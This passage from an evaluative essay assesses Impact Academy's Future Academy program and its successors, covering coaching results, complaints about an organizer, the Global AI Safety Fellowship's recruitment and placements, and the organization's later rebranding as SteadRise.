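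In its summary, Impact Academy credits coaching with much of the apparent gain in well-being. But every fellow also had retreats, mentors and new friends, so the before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of coaching from the rest. Eighteen fellows gave more direct evidence by assessing the coaching itself. They rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8 on average, compared with 9.6 for the whole program. They estimated that it had increased their involvement in the program by 30.5% on average, with a median of 25%. It is hard to know what a fellow means by being 25% more involved, so the figure is best read as meaning that they felt somewhat more involved.

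In written answers, fellows and coaches most often mentioned self-understanding, confidence, goal-setting and more ambitious career plans. One fellow reported negative effects, saying that the sessions took time, that preparing for them was a little stressful, and that they felt slightly guilty because someone else might have got more out of the coaching. The organizers wanted to keep the coaching but choose and train coaches more carefully, match them better with fellows, and start the sessions weeks or months into the program.

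### Complaints about an organizer

Three fellows said that one of the organizers had been too intense about some effective altruism ideas, unprofessional, and judgmental. This behavior made them uncomfortable and less inclined to engage with the effective altruism community. The forum summary mentions that the organizer was too pushy, but not the other two criticisms.

The three fellows were a seventh of those who finished. Open Philanthropy was paying to introduce promising people to these ideas, and the program had the opposite effect on these three. The general survey question about negative effects would not have revealed the problem. Only one of 21 fellows answered yes, and that fellow mentioned stress, expectations and the time and energy the program took. In a separate survey after the third retreat, fellows described the culture as very welcoming overall.

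The organizers write that none of the fellows "are hurting in any way" and that the three came forward to help the program improve. After asking about ten people for advice, they decided to keep the organizer because they trusted the person to improve and found the person's development plan convincing. For later programs, they recommended moving the organizer to another position immediately if it happened again, appointing someone to look after the community's health, and making anonymous feedback easier. These steps are sensible, although the organizer's own colleagues, in a core team of only five, made the decision to keep the person. The organizers deserve credit for publishing the complaints, because donors and future applicants would probably never have heard of them otherwise.

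### The follow-up

The organizers acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say that causal claims are very difficult with such small groups and no random assignment, and they describe themselves as "obviously biased". They would have liked to make the comparison more rigorous or have someone else do it. They also thought that being too enthusiastic about their own impact was a likely mistake, and worried that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

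Impact Academy planned to survey the fellows again in December 2023, about eight months after the program, check their LinkedIn profiles and possibly interview them. The plan covered only the fellows, so it could have shown whether those rated 10 had found relevant jobs, but not how the rejected applicants were doing by then.

Impact Academy (now SteadRise) does not appear to have published any results from this follow-up. Schmidt posted the evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum on July 8, 2023, and his later posts there do not discuss the 21 fellows.

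## What came after, and what is known about the Global AI Safety Fellowship?

The organizers considered Future Academy a successful experiment but didn't want to repeat it in exactly the same form. Impact Academy recommended recruiting more people from the Global South while keeping a small focus on the Nordic countries. It also wanted to explore working with early- and mid-career people, because others in the movement seemed very interested in candidates with at least three years' experience. It suggested that several organizations could jointly hire an outside evaluator, and said it should consider running a randomized trial in 2024 or 2025.

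Impact Academy's later programs mostly follow the advice about whom to recruit, but there is no public sign that it acted on the advice about evaluation.

A trial would have been hard to run at Future Academy's size. Suppose 30% of suitable applicants would find relevant jobs without the program, and the program doubled that to 60%, which would be a very large effect. The organizers would need about 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Future Academy admitted 25, so they would have had to pool two cohorts or run the trial jointly with another program.

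### India and Axiom Futures

In 2023 Impact Academy planned two programs. One was a second Future Academy in India, which followed the advice on the Global South and which Impact Academy described as already under way. The other, which followed the advice on experience, was an online AI policy fellowship built around mentoring and project work, for people in the first half of a policy career or graduating from top schools. Impact Academy does not appear to have published results or participant numbers for either program.

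By 2024, Impact Academy's work in India was called Axiom Futures, a research and field-building initiative that Impact Academy had helped set up. It is unclear whether the second Future Academy became Axiom Futures or ran separately. Axiom Futures had the narrower purpose of finding technically gifted people in India and helping them into AI safety.

Its larger program was an eight-to-ten-week course open to students and young professionals from any discipline. According to Axiom Futures' *Announcing open applications for the AI Safety Careers Course India 2024!*, participants would complete one module a week and discuss it in a seminar, and some would go on to a project. The course was mainly for Indians at home and abroad, but it also welcomed applicants from elsewhere, especially the Global South.

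The smaller program, for aspiring researchers, was a two-month, full-time pilot that Axiom Futures launched in June 2024. Each fellow worked with a mentor on a technical alignment project and received a stipend, housing and office space in Bangalore, and a week in London. Impact Academy's earlier program, Future Academy, had offered no technical AI training. The pilot also connected Impact Academy with FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research and later became a partner in the Global AI Safety Fellowship. Axiom Futures' research manager was an engineer at FAR.AI, and another person listed on Axiom Futures' page advised FAR.AI on research.

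Axiom Futures doesn't seem to have published outcomes for the course or the pilot. Two months is short for a research project, so counting papers would be a harsh way to judge the pilot. The number of fellows still working on AI safety a year later would be a more useful measure.

### Placements instead of retreats

Impact Academy advertised the Global AI Safety Fellowship in late 2024, with applications open until December 31. The fellowship offered three to six months of full-time research at an AI safety organization.

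| | Future Academy | Global AI Safety Fellowship, as advertised |
|---|---|---|
| People sought | Newcomers to effective altruism, mostly students | People with outstanding technical records |
| Subject | Effective altruism and several global risks | AI safety research |
| Time | Four weekends, reading and a project over six months | Three to six months of full-time work |
| Setting | Retreats and online events | A partner organization's office |
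| Money for fellows | No fee, and $20,000 in project awards | Salary, living expenses and research costs |

The organizers had advised others to decide where they want fellows to end up and design the program backward from there, and the fellowship's use of placements closely fits that advice. They also kept the one-to-one coaching, and they dropped the effective altruism branding, in line with their advice to try programs without it.

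Descriptions of the fellowship gave different examples of a qualified candidate. Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* gives the examples of more than a year of relevant programming work and a strong background in machine learning, which university courses could provide. *Impact Academy Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025 (Fully-funded)*, a listing by Ogar (2024), gives tougher examples, which are a first-author research paper, a year at a leading technology firm, or a score in the top 1% on a standardized test. Impact Academy's *Talent Identification Advisor*, which concerns the hiring of part-time recruiters, lists even stronger candidates for them to look for, including medalists from the international science Olympiads and the top 0.1% in India's engineering entrance exam.

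People like that have many other options, which makes the fellowship's contribution harder to judge. An Olympiad medalist at a trading firm in Mumbai might never have considered AI safety without a recruiter's call. But Impact Academy also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked recruiters to contact effective altruism and AI safety groups. Someone from those groups with a first-author paper could probably have applied to FAR.AI directly. Future Academy had turned away highly engaged applicants for this reason, but the fellowship had no such rule.

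Impact Academy offered recruiters $30 an hour for 10 to 12 hours a week for up to eight weeks, or at most $2,880, plus a $2,000 bonus for each new candidate who won a placement. It offered the same bonus to any member of the public who referred a successful candidate. The bonus equals Future Academy's whole advertising budget and nearly a fifth of its total spending per fellow who finished. Because the bonus depended on selection, Impact Academy risked little money on poor referrals, but the amount did not depend on how well the fellow later did.

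Selection took four to six weeks and included technical assessments, in line with the organizers' earlier advice to use work tests. Fellows would also get a funded boot camp in AI safety and help preparing for interviews. Opportunities for Africans, another site that listed the fellowship, said it would start in February or March 2025. Someone who applied on the last day would have finished selection between about January 28 and February 11, which left little time for a boot camp and a visa.

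Impact Academy planned to let fellows with visa delays work from shared offices at "global AI safety hubs". They would still have had a project and a salary, but less of the daily contact with experienced researchers that makes an in-person placement valuable. Visa trouble is also likely to most affect people from the regions that Impact Academy most wanted to reach. Another approach is to hold the program in such a region. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes ten fellows who spent three months in Cape Town with mentors from institutions including Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and MIT.

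Impact Academy named four of its partners: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, FAR.AI, the London company Conjecture, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. Some versions of the list, including the one in andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications*, add Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Impact Academy didn't say how many fellows each partner would take, or whether any partner had promised to take one.

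The announcement was also inconsistent about whether fellows could stay on full-time. It first said they "may" have opportunities to do so, depending on performance and mutual fit, but later said those who performed well would have "reliable opportunities". The first wording is safer, because Impact Academy could not hire anyone on a partner's behalf. Anthropic, which runs a fellowship and can hire from it directly, reports that over 35% of its past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety.

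### Doubts on LessWrong

Impact Academy also posted the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, where early readers downvoted it. One reader was tempted to apply but asked whether the program was reputable. Impact Academy's representative guessed that the account's original username had put people off, and linked to Twitter posts by people at the partner organizations sharing the fellowship. Those posts are modest evidence that the partnerships were real.

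Another reader said the post felt "very salesy" and objected that it came from an organization's account. This reader also disputed that the partners were the world's leading AI safety organizations. The reader thought that perhaps only FAR.AI, of those named, deserved the title, and disliked giving it to any organization. The reader also complained that Impact Academy hadn't said whether the fellowship was about existential risk or near-term problems such as bias and censorship, and considered work on the latter far less valuable and usually harmful.

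The representative replied that the sales tone was deliberate, because the text was promotional material meant to attract talented people, and denied that it was dishonest. The representative said that using an organization's account had been a mistake, accepted that Impact Academy could have been more careful with the word "leading", and promised to consider the point about scope in future advertising. The LessWrong post now reads "leading AI safety organisations" where the critic had quoted "the world's leading", and it no longer names Mila. The Effective Altruism Forum post still has the stronger wording.

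The complaint about scope was the most useful to applicants, though Impact Academy asked in its announcement for an interest in reducing "the risks from advanced AI systems", which suggests a focus other than bias and censorship. The argument over "leading" matters less, because a fellow would care more about which researcher would supervise them, and Impact Academy named none.

One reader found the exchange convincing enough, and the application easy enough, to plan on applying.

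### What happened to the fellows

Searches of the web and of research papers turned up no published report on the fellowship and no named fellow, so no placements are confirmed. Fellows may still have been placed and may appear on partners' staff pages or in news reports, and Impact Academy may have reported to its donors privately. The list of partners doesn't show that anyone was placed, because an organization can agree to consider candidates and then take none.

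The best outside evidence about the fellowship comes from Condor Camp, which introduces talented students to AI safety and ran a camp for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. Condor Camp listed among its results that eight participants (33%) had applied to entry-level positions, and gave Impact Academy and Anthropic's fellowship as examples. All eight passed the first screening, and two (8%) reached later stages. Condor Camp didn't separate the two programs, so both may have been applying to Anthropic. The figures suggest that Impact Academy received applications from the Global South, and perhaps that its first screening was lenient. If one of these students had won a placement, the camp, the fellowship and the host could all have counted the same career, which is the double-counting Riley objected to.

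A fellow who started in March 2025 and stayed six months would have finished by September 2025, more than a year ago, so enough time has passed for a proper report. It would include the number of applicants, offers and placements, and the share of fellows who worked at the partner's office rather than from a hub. Beyond these basics, the most important figure is how many fellows were working on AI safety a year later, and where.

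Future Academy's scoring system would be little help in evaluating the Global AI Safety Fellowship. An internship on a priority path could earn a 10 if the person seemed likely to go further, so nearly every fellow might score a 10 on the first day of the placement. The jobs fellows hold a year later would distinguish the successes from the rest without anyone having to guess at their prospects.

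The report should also cover the finalists who were not placed. Impact Academy tested its candidates for weeks, so it could compare fellows with unplaced finalists who had similar test scores. That would be much better than the Future Academy comparison, which had no starting scores for the 14 rejected applicants. It would still be imperfect, since partners presumably chose the people they liked best.

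The report should include what the hosts would have done without the fellowship. A host might welcome a free researcher it would never have paid for, or it might have hired the same person anyway. A job offer after the placement is stronger evidence that the host values the researcher, because the host would be spending its own money.

Other fellowships have surveyed their hosts, including PIBBSS, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety. After its 2024 program, it surveyed the mentors who had supervised its fellows. Six of eight rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. Most considered the mentoring more useful than their typical work. These are small numbers from people who had volunteered, but the last question helps show whether supervising a fellow is a good use of a host's time, and Impact Academy could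 have asked each of its partners the same question in a short email.

### SteadRise

In 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, announced that Lundin, a founder of SteadRise (as Impact Academy is now called), would head its new Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds thinks the field already has many fellowships and courses for finding and developing people but lacks organizations able to hire them. If so, a placement program can grow only as fast as the organizations that host its participants.

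On its careers page, SteadRise describes itself as an AI safety field-builder that supports "experienced talent" and says it is building an executive team. The job in its *Director of Programs* listing is to lead programs that move experienced professionals into full-time AI safety work, for £85,000 to £100,000 a year and preferably in London. Of its 2023 advice, the organization has therefore followed the part about experience most fully. Neither page mentions the Global South.

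SteadRise also describes its purpose as "enabling many hours of direct AI safety work". If it measures its results in hours, they will be much easier to check than a forecast of someone's career, but an hour of routine work would count as much as an hour of excellent work.
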